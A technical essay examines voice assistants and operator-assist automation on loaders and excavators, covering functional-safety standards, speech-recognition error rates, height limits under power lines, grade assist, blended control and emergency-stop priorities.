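Attachment power is the hardest class to judge from what Bobcat has published, because "auxiliary controls" could mean setting how much oil reaches a mulcher or starting the flow that makes it spin. Starting the flow is far more dangerous if a ground worker is clearing a branch from the cutting drum. Too much oil can also drive a tool faster than it was built to run. Carleton Equipment's dealer page *Built to Boost Productivity at Every Jobsite* lists flows from 17.6 to 23.6 gallons a minute for four of the track loaders.

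According to the same page, the assistant "automatically applies optimal hydraulic settings" when the operator switches attachments. But Bobcat engineer Chad Swenson says the assistant only offers to apply them, which gives the operator a chance to refuse.

*사람이 없다"…건설기계업계, 완전 무인화보다 '작업 보조' 먼저* (설, 2026), a Korean news report, lists coupling an attachment among the functions that speech controls, but Bobcat's own page doesn't. The reporter may have paraphrased "attachment settings" from The Korea Times, since the rest of the two lists closely match. Voice-controlled coupling would be a serious addition because an attachment that comes loose can fall on someone.

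### Changing the response while driving

Swenson's example of an experienced operator who changes the response rates while crossing a site shows why a function's class doesn't determine how dangerous it is. When the loader is standing still with its joysticks centred, a new response rate has no effect until the next push, but the same request can change the loader's speed if the operator is already holding a joystick forward.

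Suppose that pushing the joystick halfway moves the loader at 4 miles an hour in the old setting and 6 in the new one. If the new setting applies immediately, the loader speeds up by 2 miles an hour while the operator's hand stays still. Any proportional control would have this effect. Neither Swenson's demonstration nor Bobcat's product page shows whether the loader applies a new setting at once, phases it in, or waits for the operator to release the joystick.

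Operators had to stop to use the old three-level menu, so the setting changed with the machine at rest, which was an accidental safety benefit. A manufacturer could restore this protection by accepting a spoken request at any time but delaying the change until the joysticks return to the centre. Swenson's operator would lose little, since he wants the new response for a task at the other end of the site and will probably stop when he gets there.

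A gentler setting can be less safe if it also makes the loader slow down more gradually when the operator releases the joystick, because the machine then travels further before it stops. At 5 miles an hour, an extra half-second delay before slowing adds nearly 4 feet. A rule that delayed only sharper settings would let this change take effect immediately.

Steering drift compensation is a better candidate for a spoken change while the machine is moving. According to Bobcat's catalogue, it makes minor steering adjustments, which help when an attachment sits off to one side. If the software corrects in the wrong direction, a loader that pulls to the right will pull further right. The operator should feel that within a few yards, and a low cap on each adjustment would give them time to correct it.

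### How engineers grade a safety function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. For example, a switch may stop a belt when someone opens the steel guard over it. If the switch fails, the belt could keep running. Stopping the belt is therefore a safety function, meaning a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The guard itself is not part of functional safety because it protects people without any control system.

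ISO 13849, an international standard for machinery, gives engineers a method for deciding how reliable such a function must be. The current edition of its main part, ISO 13849-1, dates from 2023. The method has three questions:

- How severe is the likely injury? A bruise that heals is slight, while an amputation or a death is serious.
- How often, or for how long, are people exposed to the hazard?
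- If the dangerous event begins, can people avoid the harm?

The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. If the likely injury is serious, the function needs at least level c, which applies when people seldom meet the hazard and can usually avoid it. The requirement rises to d if people are frequently exposed to the hazard or can scarcely avoid it, and to e if both apply. If the likely injury is slight, the same questions lead to levels a to c.

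Each level corresponds to a range of average dangerous failure rates. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from protecting people, so a fault that only shuts the machine down doesn't count.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
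| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million to 100 million hours |

One example is a function that keeps a loader from lurching forward when the operator hasn't asked it to move. A lurch could kill a ground worker in the loader's path, so the potential injury is serious. The function would need level d on a site where people seldom come near but would have no time to jump clear, and level e in a narrow yard where people constantly walk past. This is a simplified use of the method, and an actual assessment would also consider the loader's speed and its other safeguards.

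ISO 19014 adapts this approach to earth-moving machinery, such as loaders and excavators. Its five parts, published between 2018 and 2022, cover the required performance level, hardware, environmental tests, software and data transmission, and typical levels for common machine functions. The series suits these machines better than a general factory standard because the operator is often part of the protection. If one control fails, the operator may notice and stop the machine with another.

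The scope of ISO 19014 also supports treating wipers and lights separately. It excludes controls that neither reduce a hazard nor perform a control function, if the operator would be aware of a failure, and gives windscreen wipers and headlights as examples. A drive mode fits this exclusion less easily because the operator may not know it has changed until the machine moves. Engineers call this mistaken belief about the current setting "mode confusion".

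### Why speech can request but not protect

An estimate of dangerous speech errors shows how far a voice assistant falls short of these levels. Assume, as in the earlier example of a fleet, that an operator makes 60 requests in an eight-hour shift and that 3 percent go wrong. Assume also that only one error in a thousand is dangerous, which is generous if most requests concern lights and wipers. The rate is then

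$$\frac{60}{8} \times 0.03 \times \frac{1}{1000} = 0.225 \times 0.001 = 0.000225 \text{ dangerous errors an hour.}$$

The upper limit for level d is 0.000001, so the assistant's rate of dangerous errors would be 225 times too high. It would also be more than twice the limit for level a, the least demanding level. To meet level d with the same number of requests, either the assistant could make no more than about one error in 7,500 requests, or no more than about one in 225,000 of its errors could be dangerous.

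Adding a second speech recogniser would not close the gap. If the two were independent and the machine acted only when they agreed, both would be wrong in at most 0.09 percent of requests. That gives 0.00000675 dangerous errors an hour, nearly seven times the bound for level d. In practice the two would not be independent, because both would pick up noise from the same breaker through the same windows.

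The comparison is imperfect because the rates in ISO 13849 mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a worn relay or a broken sensor wire. A speech recogniser that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" has no broken part, and it may repeat the mistake whenever the accent and noise are the same. Engineers control design faults of that kind by specifying what software must do, reviewing it and testing it. They can do this for a short program that compares a number with a limit, but nobody can inspect a language model's four billion parameters and establish what it will do with every sentence. Even an assistant with a much lower error rate would therefore be hard to approve as a safety function.

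Testing cannot easily fill that gap either. If a fleet works for a number of hours without a dangerous error, the true hourly error rate is below three divided by that number, with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below 0.000001 per hour would take 3 million hours without a dangerous error, or about 1,900 machines each working 1,600 hours. A software update to the recogniser could make the result out of date.

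A separate controller should perform the safety function and check every request from the assistant. If the assistant requests a faster drive mode, the controller might allow the change only when the loader is stationary with its joysticks centred. For auxiliary oil, it might require the operator to be seated with the seat bar down. The controller must use its own sensors for these checks, because otherwise an error in the assistant could defeat them. The performance level then applies to the controller, its sensors and the valves it uses to block movement, all of which engineers can verify.

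Like an allow-list, the controller cannot detect a recognition error that produces a valid request, so it will pass that request. The manufacturer therefore has to choose rules under which every accepted request is tolerable even when it is wrong. If a function has no such rule, it should stay on a joystick or switch. Bobcat and Caterpillar have not described a checking controller in their accounts of the assistants, nor given a performance level for any function that speech can change.

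### A height ceiling under a power line

Caterpillar's demonstration of setting a height ceiling by voice is the clearest published case of speech changing a motion limit. The operator can also set the ceiling from the control panel, but speech is quicker. NVIDIA presents this speed as the benefit of using speech to set both ceilings and floors above known utilities.

The right height depends on the voltage of the line. The American safety rule for construction equipment such as excavators, 29 CFR 1926.600, requires a clearance of at least 10 feet from live lines rated at 50 kilovolts or below. For a line 26 feet above the ground, the highest permitted ceiling is

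$$26 - 10 = 16 \text{ feet.}$$

Above 50 kilovolts, the rule adds 0.4 inches of clearance for each additional kilovolt. A 138-kilovolt line therefore needs almost 13 feet of clearance, and the ceiling under the same wire falls to about 13 feet. A different rule covers cranes. It also starts at 10 feet but increases to 15 feet when the voltage exceeds 50 kilovolts.

The operator might ask for a height limit of 15 feet, leaving a foot to spare. If the recogniser mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the limit is 24 feet above the wire and gives no protection, but the display still shows that a limit is set. The operator may then be less careful than with no limit, because the display gives them a reason to stop watching the wire.

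A range check would catch this example. An ordinary 20-ton excavator can raise its bucket to roughly 30 feet, so software could reject a 50-foot ceiling as out of reach. The check might miss "thirteen" heard as "thirty", because some machines can reach 30 feet, which is still above the wire. A green line can look the same at 13 feet and at 30, so a better display would show the ceiling as a large number beside the arm's current height.

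In Equipment World's transcript, the assistant offered Caterpillar's employee the choice of setting the height directly or using the boom's current position. He chose the position, so he didn't have to say a number. Avoiding spoken numbers removes the confusion between "fifteen" and "fifty", but this method relies on the operator putting the boom in the right place.

Copying his procedure under a live line would be dangerous. The boom would approach the wire before any limit was set, and it would probably be well within 10 feet by the time a colleague called that it was "getting very close." An operator should find out the line's height and voltage first, then set the ceiling away from the wire. The ground also has to stay level. If the limit is measured from the machine and the excavator climbs onto a 2-foot heap of soil, a 16-foot ceiling rises to 18 feet above the original ground, reducing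 the clearance from 10 feet to 8.

Zoomlion may offer something similar. In October 2022, it listed voice recognition and an "electronic fence" as options for its 21-ton ZE210GLC excavator, but did not say whether speech could move the fence (Zoomlion, 2022).

### Tightening and loosening a limit

The consequences of a wrongly transcribed height limit depend on whether the error lowers or raises it. If the speech recogniser transcribes 15 feet as 12, the arm stops early, and the operator notices as soon as the work needs more height. If it transcribes 15 as 20, the arm keeps moving, and the first sign of the mistake may be an electric arc from an overhead power line. Asking for confirmation makes more sense when an error would be hard to notice and its result severe.

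A controller can apply this principle by comparing the positions that the arm may reach before and after the change. Call these sets of positions $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$. The change tightens the limit if

$$A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}},$$

meaning that the new limit permits no position that the old one forbade. A tighter limit may take effect at once. Any other change loosens the limit, at least in part, and needs confirmation by hand, with a button. Lowering a ceiling from 16 to 14 feet is a tightening. Moving a boundary sideways forbids some positions but permits new ones, so it needs confirmation.

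If a lower height limit takes effect immediately while the arm is above it, the controller should block further upward movement without pulling the arm down, since an uncommanded movement could hit someone. It should also let the operator lower the arm out of the forbidden space.

The rule has a gap when no limit has been set yet. Any ceiling is tighter than none, so "fifteen" misheard as "fifty" would count as a tightening and take effect without confirmation. This is harmful only because the operator believes the arm will stop at 15 feet. The controller can enforce a new ceiling immediately but mark it as unconfirmed on the display, showing the green line only after the operator has read the height and pressed the button.

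The main objection to extra steps is that they may lead operators to stop setting limits. On a road with overhead wires every few dozen yards, an operator might have to raise and lower the height limit all day. An operator who tires of pressing the button may leave the limit off, or set it once, too high to ever restrict the machine.

Even a small drop in use could cancel the benefit of confirmation. Suppose operators working under wires set a spoken ceiling on 90 jobs out of 100, and 3 percent of those ceilings are dangerously high. That leaves 12.7 jobs unprotected, 2.7 with a wrong ceiling and 10 with none. Now suppose confirmation catches nine in ten of the errors, but operators set a ceiling on only 80 jobs. Wrong ceilings fall to 0.24, but 20 jobs have no ceiling, so 20.24 are unprotected. On these assumed figures, confirmation does more harm than good if it deters operators from setting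 a ceiling on three or more jobs in 100.

That count treats a wrong ceiling as no worse than a missing one. An operator who knows there is no ceiling has a reason to watch the wire, but one who trusts a wrong ceiling may look elsewhere. If a wrong ceiling is more than about four times as dangerous as none, confirmation is safer even after use falls to 80 jobs. No published study has measured either the drop in use or the relative danger for these assistants. The sensible design makes the hand step as small as possible, with one button within thumb's reach, and requires nothing extra when an operator lowers an existing ceiling.

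### When speech moves the vehicle

Manufacturers have also used speech to move vehicles directly, most clearly in warehouses. An order-picking truck carries a worker along the racks while they collect goods for shipment. In Yale Materials Handling's *Voice controlled end rider with Honeywell technology* (2021), the operator drives the truck to a rack in manual mode and then speaks a set command. The truck switches to automatic mode and advances a pre-programmed distance. Other set commands stop it or sound the horn. The operator wears a Honeywell headset instead of the glove or other wearable control that Yale says its competitors required.

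Yale offered the system on two pallet trucks, the MPE060VH and MPE080VH. The truck needed power-assisted steering, automatic coast control, platform lights and a voltage converter, and cold-store versions required consultation with the factory. Yale listed toe guards, blue lights and visible alarms as incompatible, but noted that they were available as a standalone option. Blue lights and visible alarms can warn people on foot that a truck is coming. Yale's document dates from March 2021 and does not show whether the company still sells the system.

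The truck's design limits what a misheard command can do. Its set commands contain no numbers that the recogniser could mishear, and the truck moves only horizontally, over a preset distance. Zoomlion's 2022 excavator accepts a much wider range of requests. If it heard "rotate nineteen degrees" as "ninety", the upper body would turn 71 degrees too far, and a bucket 20 feet from the centre would swing about 25 extra feet, possibly across a ground worker's path. Zoomlion gives no error rate and does not describe a check that would prevent such an error.

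In May 2026, XCMG, another Chinese manufacturer, demonstrated a crane that responded to speech and gestures with nobody in the cab (XCMG, 2026). In its announcement, the company described the responses as precise but gave no test results. A demonstration with a prepared audience is weak evidence of how the crane would respond on a noisy site, where several people might be speaking and a lifted load could swing.

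Even with Yale's simple design, the truck can miss a spoken "stop", and Yale Materials Handling publishes no figure for how often this happens. If the truck is moving at a walking pace of 3 miles an hour and the operator takes two seconds to notice the miss and repeat the command, the truck travels almost 9 feet further, unless it reaches the end of its programmed distance first.

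## Automation that moves the machine while the operator holds the joysticks

Grade assist moves part of an excavator's arm so that the bucket follows a set surface. The operator pushes a joystick to keep the arm moving and lets go to stop it, which is more dependable than saying "stop". Other functions need less manual input. On some excavators, for example, one press of a button returns the bucket to its digging angle.

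### Grading a flat surface

Grading means shaping the ground to a set height and slope. To grade a flat surface by hand, the operator pulls the stick towards the cab while raising the boom just enough to keep the tip of the bucket at one height. The two movements are hard to match because the boom and stick each turn about a pivot, so the tip moves in arcs. For example, pulling in an outstretched stick brings the tip closer but also pushes it down into the ground.

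Grade assist works out the boom's movement from the arm's position. Let $x_1$ be the tip's horizontal distance from the boom pivot, where the boom meets the upper body, and $x_2$ its horizontal distance from the stick pivot, where the stick meets the boom. Turning about either pivot moves the tip up or down at a speed equal to the turning rate times the horizontal distance from that pivot. If the bucket doesn't turn on the stick, the tip's vertical speed is the sum of the two:

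$$v = x_1\,\omega_{\text{boom}} + x_2\,\omega_{\text{stick}}$$

Here $\omega_{\text{boom}}$ is the boom's turning rate and $\omega_{\text{stick}}$ is the stick's turning rate relative to the boom, both in radians per second and positive when the turn is upwards and outwards. On a flat surface the tip must neither rise nor sink, so $v = 0$ and

$$\omega_{\text{boom}} = -\frac{x_2}{x_1}\,\omega_{\text{stick}}.$$

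Suppose the tip is 6 metres from the boom pivot and 2 metres from the stick pivot, and the operator pulls the stick in at 12 degrees a second. To keep the tip at the same height, the boom must turn upwards at 4 degrees a second. If the boom stayed still, the tip would sink at about 42 centimetres a second. Even an error of half a degree a second in the boom's rate would move the tip up or down by 5 centimetres every second.

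The right boom rate also changes during the pull. When the tip is directly below the stick pivot, $x_2$ is zero and the boom should stay still. Once the tip passes that point toward the cab, $x_2$ is negative and the boom has to come down. When the tip is 1 metre closer to the cab than the stick pivot and 3 metres from the boom pivot, the boom must descend at 4 degrees a second. An operator working by hand therefore has to raise the boom, ease off and then lower it within one pull.

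The ratio between the stick and boom speeds depends on the arm's position, not on how fast it moves. If the operator pulls the stick half as fast, the boom also moves half as fast and the tip follows the same line. If the operator releases the stick lever, both stop. The operator controls the arm's speed but not its path, which makes the machine fairly easy to predict, since the bucket will follow the surface for as long as the operator holds the lever.

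Some systems also hold the bucket at a constant angle to the ground. The turning rates of the boom, stick and bucket must then add up to zero, so in the example the bucket opens at 8 degrees a second. Because the bucket doesn't rotate relative to the ground, the software measures $x_1$ and $x_2$ to its hinge instead of its tip. Bucket levelling on a loader works the same way but is simpler. If the lift arms turn upwards by 10 degrees, the bucket tips forward by 10 degrees relative to them. The operator still raises the arms, and the bucket stops turning when the arms stop.

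A real arm follows the equation only approximately, because oil takes time to move the cylinders and soil pushes back. Komatsu's *PC360LCi-11*, the operator's manual for a satellite-guided excavator, warns that accuracy may decrease in hard soil, with a heavily loaded bucket or before the machine has warmed up. It also describes an adjustment for a bucket that drops below the surface just after the stick starts moving.

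### How makers divide the work

Four large manufacturers have the operator control the stick during grading. In Caterpillar's *USE CAT® GRADE WITH ASSIST FOR EFFICIENCY*, the operator starts and stops the stick and sets its speed. In Volvo Construction Equipment's 2020 brochure *Volvo Active Control*, the left hand controls the stick while the right hand "takes a break". In John Deere's *Grade Management Solutions*, the operator controls the stick while the machine moves the boom and bucket. The manufacturers differ more in how automatic control ends. Construction Equipment Guide reports that Caterpillar's operators can disable it with a fingertip trigger, while Komatsu lists several conditions that end or suspend it.

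| Function | Operator's command | Controller's calculation | What ends or overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu grade assist | Stick direction and speed | How much to raise the boom | Auto/manual switch; bucket 700 mm too deep; prolonged satellite loss. Travel suspends it |
| Caterpillar Grade with Assist | Stick start, stop and speed | Boom height and bucket angle | Override trigger |
| Volvo CE automated grading | Stick speed | Boom and bucket movement | No method given in the brochure |
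| Caterpillar Swing Assist | Swing direction and speed | Where to slow down and stop | Centring the lever, then swinging again |
| Volvo CE swing control | Swing | Where to stop for the trench or pile | Joystick |
| Volvo CE swing fence | Swing | Where to stop at a boundary | Joystick cannot override it |

On the Komatsu excavator, grade assist overrides the operator's boom command when the bucket would otherwise cut below the design surface, a digital model of the finished ground. The controller then raises the boom even if the operator is moving the lever to lower it. Grade assist on this machine does not lower the boom automatically, but the boom needs to come down near the end of a pull. An operator who holds the lever in the lowering position can keep the bucket on the surface throughout its reach, because the controller prevents it from going too deep. Caterpillar offers a choice between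 automating the boom in both directions and leaving the operator in full control once the stick passes vertical on its way in.

The Komatsu arm is harder to predict near the limits of the automatic mode. If the bucket is less than 500 millimetres below the design surface, grade assist works to bring it back up. Between 500 and 700 millimetres, the controller only stops the arm from digging deeper. At 700 millimetres, the controller returns the arm to manual control and the protection ends. Komatsu therefore tells users to set the design surface at least 700 millimetres away from a buried pipe.

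The automatic mode also goes on standby when the machine travels or the bucket leaves the area covered by the digital model. If the bucket left the area, the mode resumes when it returns. An operator who swings back into that area while lowering the boom may feel the arm slow sharply or stop with a jolt. A bar on the screen is green while the controller is acting and blue while it is on standby, but the operator has to look at it. If the satellite receiver has to restart its position fix, the factory settings keep the automatic mode available for 60 seconds or 250 degrees of total swing, while motion sensors estimate the machine's position. Komatsu recommends waiting for the fix to return before continuing to work.

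More seriously, the function can block a movement that would protect the operator. An operator who feels the excavator tipping may try to brace it by pushing the bucket against the ground, and the controller may stop the bucket at the design surface. The manual therefore warns that the arm may not move as intended in an emergency.

Komatsu's advertising is much less cautious than the manual. On its European page for current excavators, the company promises that operators no longer need to check the monitor constantly and invites them to "Just relax and be productive". The manual covers an older model, and newer ones have added functions. SAE International's *Komatsu augments intelligent machine control in new excavator* (2025), for example, reports factory-fitted three-dimensional boundary control on the PC220LCi-12. But a smoother controller would still need data on the machine's position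 and the intended shape of the finished ground, so the manual's warnings are a better guide than the advertising.

On Komatsu's bulldozers, by contrast, the blade tracks the design surface even when the operator doesn't touch its lever, according to the D61EXi-24 manual, but any lever movement by the operator takes priority, according to the D65EXi-18 manual. An operator who moves from the bulldozer to the excavator could reasonably expect the lever to take priority there too, and find that the boom rises against it.

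### Swing stops and one-press functions

Caterpillar's Swing Assist saves an operator from judging the same stopping point dozens of times an hour. The operator swings the bucket to the truck or trench once and stores the position. On later swings, the machine slows and stops there even if the operator keeps pushing the joystick. To go past it, the operator must first centre the joystick, so they are unlikely to override the stop by holding on too long. Volvo CE's swing control serves a similar purpose, but the company's fence protects people and objects beside the machine, which explains why the joystick can't override it in the version described in the 2020 brochure. With all three features, the operator can predict where the upper body will stop if they remember which positions are active.

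After emptying the bucket, the operator needs to turn it back to the angle for the next cut. Volvo CE offers an automatic return to dig that does this "with the press of a button". The operator chooses the angle and when the bucket returns to it, but doesn't have to hold a lever while the bucket turns.

Suppose an automatic return must turn the bucket 60 degrees at 30 degrees a second. The bucket moves for 2 seconds after the operator presses the button, and a tip 1.5 metres from the hinge travels almost 1.6 metres. The operator may be lowering the boom or swinging at the same time. The tip's path then combines the operator's movements with the controller's, so its position along the way is harder to predict than the bucket's final angle. Releasing every joystick may not stop the bucket, because none of them is driving it. A good design would let any push on the bucket lever cancel the return,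 since an operator who sees something wrong is likely to reach for that lever first.

### Blended control

With grade assist, the operator and the controller move different parts of the arm. Blended control mixes their commands to the same part. If $h$ is the speed that the operator commands and $r$ is the speed that the controller computes, the machine moves at

$$u = (1-a)\,h + a\,r,$$

where $a$ is the controller's share, from 0 for manual control to 1 for full automation. Enes (2010), in *Blended Shared Control of Zermelo's Navigation Problem*, proposed this continual merging for machines such as excavators and found that it reduced completion times in a navigation task.

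*Shared Control Policies and Task Learning for Hydraulic Earth-Moving Machinery* (Allain, 2017) describes software that shares control with the operator while loading a truck. The software first learned the stages of the job from recordings of an experienced operator. Then, as the operator worked, it predicted the current stage, computed a path to the next position and averaged the command for following that path with the operator's own command. Allain tested the method on a one-twelfth-scale hydraulic excavator. Digging efficiency, the mass of soil moved divided by the cycle time, rose by 18 percent on average.

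*Blended Shared Control of a Hydraulic Excavator* (2017), a conference paper on the same work, reports that every operator's efficiency improved but that the effect on cycle time depended on skill and style. For example, an operator whose cycle took 10 percent longer but moved 30 percent more soil would still be about 18 percent more efficient. It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to a full-size machine, where the arm has far more momentum and a bad prediction can hurt someone.

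Blending makes the machine harder to predict because the operator knows $h$ but not $r$. Suppose that both have an equal share and the controller, expecting the next stop to be the truck, commands a swing of 20 degrees a second to the right. The operator sees a ground worker there and swings left at 10 degrees a second. The result is

$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 20 = 5 \text{ degrees a second to the right,}$$

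towards the ground worker. If the operator lets go, the upper body turns right at 10 degrees a second. Releasing the joystick stops grade assist, but here it makes things worse. Designers can prevent this by setting $a$ to zero whenever the operator centres the joystick or pushes against the controller. Allain also considered varying $a$ with the software's confidence in its prediction, which would reduce the problem unless the software was confident and wrong.

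*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) combined a driver's commands with automatic obstacle avoidance in equal shares, a value the researchers chose by rule of thumb. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), people driving a robot remotely felt "resistance" when they tried to take a different route from the controller's, which they sometimes did because they knew its route was wrong. Some participants found the assistance helpful, and others thought it held them back.

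*SAPS* (2026) compared ways of combining a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Fourteen people controlled a simulated robot arm. They completed 44 percent of attempts under manual control and the same share with a fixed, equal blend of their commands and the model's. Success rose to 65.5 percent when the person's command could take over from the model's, and the best method reached 75 percent. On a 0-to-100 workload questionnaire, takeover scored 16.8 points lower than manual control. Blending scored 4.1 points higher than manual control, probably because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model.

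Blending did better in the same study's test on a real robot arm, where it reduced workload by 15.3 points, close to the 17.6 for takeover, and 4 of 13 participants liked it best. Blending seems to work well while the person and the software agree about where to go, but an excavator operator most needs to predict the machine when operator and software disagree.

People can adapt to changing assistance with practice. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-handed remote control, operators who were unaware that authority had shifted could experience brief mental friction and tense opposing muscles until they adjusted. Assistance that adapted to the operator's state felt mildly unpredictable at first, but operators felt no less in control. This adjustment period poses little danger in a remote-control laboratory, but it is dangerous when a pipe layer is working in the trench.

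### Measured gains and advertised gains

Manufacturers advertise large gains from grade assist. Caterpillar claims 45 percent less grading time and up to 25 percent less fuel, John Deere says its grade management tools let users grade at least 37 percent faster, and Volvo CE claimed 45 percent faster grading and twice the accuracy in a 2020 brochure. Neither Caterpillar's page nor Volvo CE's brochure includes the number of operators behind the figures, their skill level or what they graded.

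The percentages are also hard to compare. Cutting the time by 45 percent lets an operator do 82 percent more work in a day, whereas working 45 percent faster cuts the time by only 31 percent. In its brochure, Volvo CE puts its figure under the heading "Double your productivity", which would require a 50 percent cut in time. On its current page, the company goes further by promising to finish two-day grading jobs in one shift. For Caterpillar's system, ForConstructionPros' *New Cat Automated Grade Controls Usher in More Efficient Excavators* gives both 30 and 45 percent and attributes the larger number to a company estimate. Both figures might come from a single test, since working 45 percent faster cuts the time by about 30 percent. If so, Caterpillar's claim of 45 percent less time would be too high.

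"Twice the accuracy" is also unclear without a baseline. Caterpillar's instructions for checking its system allow a variation of up to 30 millimetres from a known mark. That may be fine for the bottom of a trench, but a crew would probably want to check a finer finish by other means. Both companies also say that fewer people need to enter the trench to measure its depth. This may be the most valuable benefit, because it keeps ground workers out of the bucket's reach even if the operator works no faster.

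Independent researchers have measured a related function on forestry cranes, called boom-tip control. The operator steers the tip of the crane directly, and the software works out how each section must move. The operator keeps more control than with grade assist because they still choose the tip's path. The studies therefore show the value of having software coordinate the joints, but not the effect of letting it choose the path as well.

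In *Forwarder crane's boom tip control system and beginner-level operators* (2017), Manner, Gelin and colleagues tested boom-tip control on a crane with a 10-metre reach, mounted on a John Deere forwarder, a vehicle that collects logs and carries them out of the forest. The beginners, who were vocational students, were more productive with boom-tip control than with the conventional system. In a later review of the field studies, Manner and Lundström put the students' saving at 25 to 30 percent of crane-work time. The saving over a whole shift would be smaller, at 12.5 to 15 percent if crane work took up half the shift.

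Experienced operators benefit too, though perhaps less consistently. Manner, Mörk and Englund (2019) found in *Comparing forwarder boom-control systems based on an automatically recorded follow-up dataset* that boom-tip control saved time during ordinary work. Forest Machine Magazine's *Harvester crane tip control* describes a field study in which two operators with decades of experience used a harvester, a machine that fells and cuts trees. Tip control had the potential to save time, but the results differed between the two operators, and two are too few to show how typical either was.

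Most of this evidence also comes from studies of one manufacturer's system. Manner, Mörnberg and Ersson note that all earlier scientific studies of boom-tip control used John Deere's system, and they chose another maker's machine for their own experiment with novices. Together, the forestry studies make it plausible that grade assist saves time, particularly for beginners, but they don't support a figure as high as 45 percent for excavators.

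### Does assistance erode manual skill?

Grade assist removes the need to practise the hardest part of grading, the boom movement that rises, fades and reverses within a single pull. An experienced operator who stops practising it might lose the skill, and a novice who starts on an assisted machine might never acquire it. Both concerns are plausible, but higher output with assistance is not evidence for or against either.

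In the 2017 forwarder experiment, boom-tip control made beginners more productive without significantly changing how quickly they improved, as measured by the slopes of their learning curves. This is some evidence against the idea that assistance stops people from learning. But each curve measures improvement only with the system in use, so a beginner could get steadily better at steering the crane's tip and still be unable to coordinate its joints by hand.

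The forestry results leave the claim of skill loss open. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups of novices equal practice, one with grade assist and one without, and then have both grade by hand. They could also measure how well experienced operators grade by hand before and after several months of assisted work. If the assisted groups did worse, researchers could then measure how much practice they needed to catch up.

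Manual skill still matters because grade assist doesn't work everywhere. On the Komatsu excavator, the operator has to take over manually when pushing the stick out on a design slope steeper than 70 degrees, and automatic mode ends if satellite positioning is lost for long enough. An operator who has only controlled the speed would then have to guide the bucket as well. A contractor could prepare novices for this by having them regularly grade by hand on rough ground, where a second pass can fix an uneven one.

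## Overriding and stopping the machine

Letting go of the joystick stops grade assist, but it may not stop a mulcher drum that is already spinning or a bucket that is returning to its digging angle after a single button press. The operator therefore has to know what each control stops. The machine also needs a fixed order of priority for commands, because the joystick, the radar and the voice assistant can give it conflicting ones at once.

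### Which command wins

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode, but the stop must not hinder measures such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. A single human action must trigger the stop, which then stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review in October 2025.

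ISO 13850 does not rank the remaining commands against each other. A sensible order for a loader or excavator would be:

1. Emergency stop and interlocks, which block motion unless a condition is met, such as a lowered seat bar
2. The operator releasing the joystick
3. Automatic protection, such as radar that slows a reversing loader
4. The operator pushing the joystick
5. Requests from the voice assistant

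The joystick appears twice because releasing it and pushing it should be handled differently. No automatic function should keep a loader driving after the operator has let go. But a push should not always override the radar, because the operator may be reversing towards someone they haven't seen, which is the situation the radar is meant for.

For a loader's travel speed, this order reduces to a short formula:

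$$v = g \times \min(v_{\text{joystick}},\ v_{\text{protection}})$$

Here $v_{\text{joystick}}$ is the speed the operator requests with the joystick, and $v_{\text{protection}}$ is the highest speed the automatic protection allows. The factor $g$ is 0 when an interlock or emergency stop is active and 1 otherwise. If the operator requests 6 km/h and the radar limits the speed to 2 km/h, the loader travels at 2 km/h. If the operator lets go of the joystick, the loader stops, whatever the radar limit. The equation has no term for the voice assistant. The assistant can change the drive mode, which changes the speed requested by a given push, but a centred joystick sets the requested speed to zero in every mode.

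The formula works only if slower is safer, which is usually true of a loader in a yard but not of a loader stalled on a railway crossing, or of an excavator that is starting to tip and has to lower its bucket to the ground. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Operators therefore also need a way to move a machine when its protective system is preventing it from moving.

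### What each control stops

The table describes typical loaders and excavators. Models differ, so operators have to check the manual for their machine.

| Control | What it usually cuts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick released to neutral | The movements that this joystick commands | Engine, pumps, attachment and one-press functions |
| Loader's seat bar raised | Drive, lift arms and bucket tilt | Engine; on some models, oil to the attachment |
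| Excavator's lockout lever | Joystick control of the arm, swing and tracks | Engine and main pumps; pressure in the arm's cylinders |
| Stop button or ignition switch | Engine, and with it the pumps | Spinning parts; pressure in hoses and cylinders |

On many excavators the joysticks send low-pressure oil to the large valves that feed the cylinders, and the lockout lever cuts off that supply. The large valves then close, and the oil they trap holds the arm up. This makes it safer for the operator to climb out, since a sleeve that catches on a joystick won't swing the machine. Standing under the arm is still dangerous, because a burst hose can let it fall.

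Some hazards remain after the engine stops. A heavy mulcher drum keeps turning on its momentum after the oil stops driving it. Some machines also have accumulators, which use compressed gas to keep oil under pressure and can hold that pressure long after the engine has stopped. A mechanic who disconnects a hose while the oil is still under pressure may be hit by a jet of it.

An emergency stop that cut all power could be dangerous on a slope if the brakes needed that power. ISO 13850 requires the stop to leave other safety functions working, and lists brakes among the equipment that may have to keep operating. It also requires that nobody should have to consider the consequences before deciding to use the stop. The designer therefore has to work out in advance what happens to a raised load, because an operator who sees a ground worker fall won't have time to think about it.

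### Two injuries with demolition machines

Stopping a machine does not free a person it has already caught. *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots*, from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, describes two accidents with demolition machines that have a three-part hydraulic arm. The operator stands outside the machine with a controller instead of sitting in a cab.

In one accident, an operator who was reportedly experienced with these machines wore the controller at his waist. He had repositioned the machine and, without engaging the emergency stop, went to move its power cable before lowering an outrigger, one of the legs that steady the machine. When he bumped the controller against the machine, the machine moved and pinned him between the outrigger and a wall. A co-worker found him slumped over the controller and tried to use it, but the machine wouldn't move.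 Other workers cut the power and pushed the machine with a skid-steer loader, freeing him after several attempts. His chest was severely crushed and he missed months of work.

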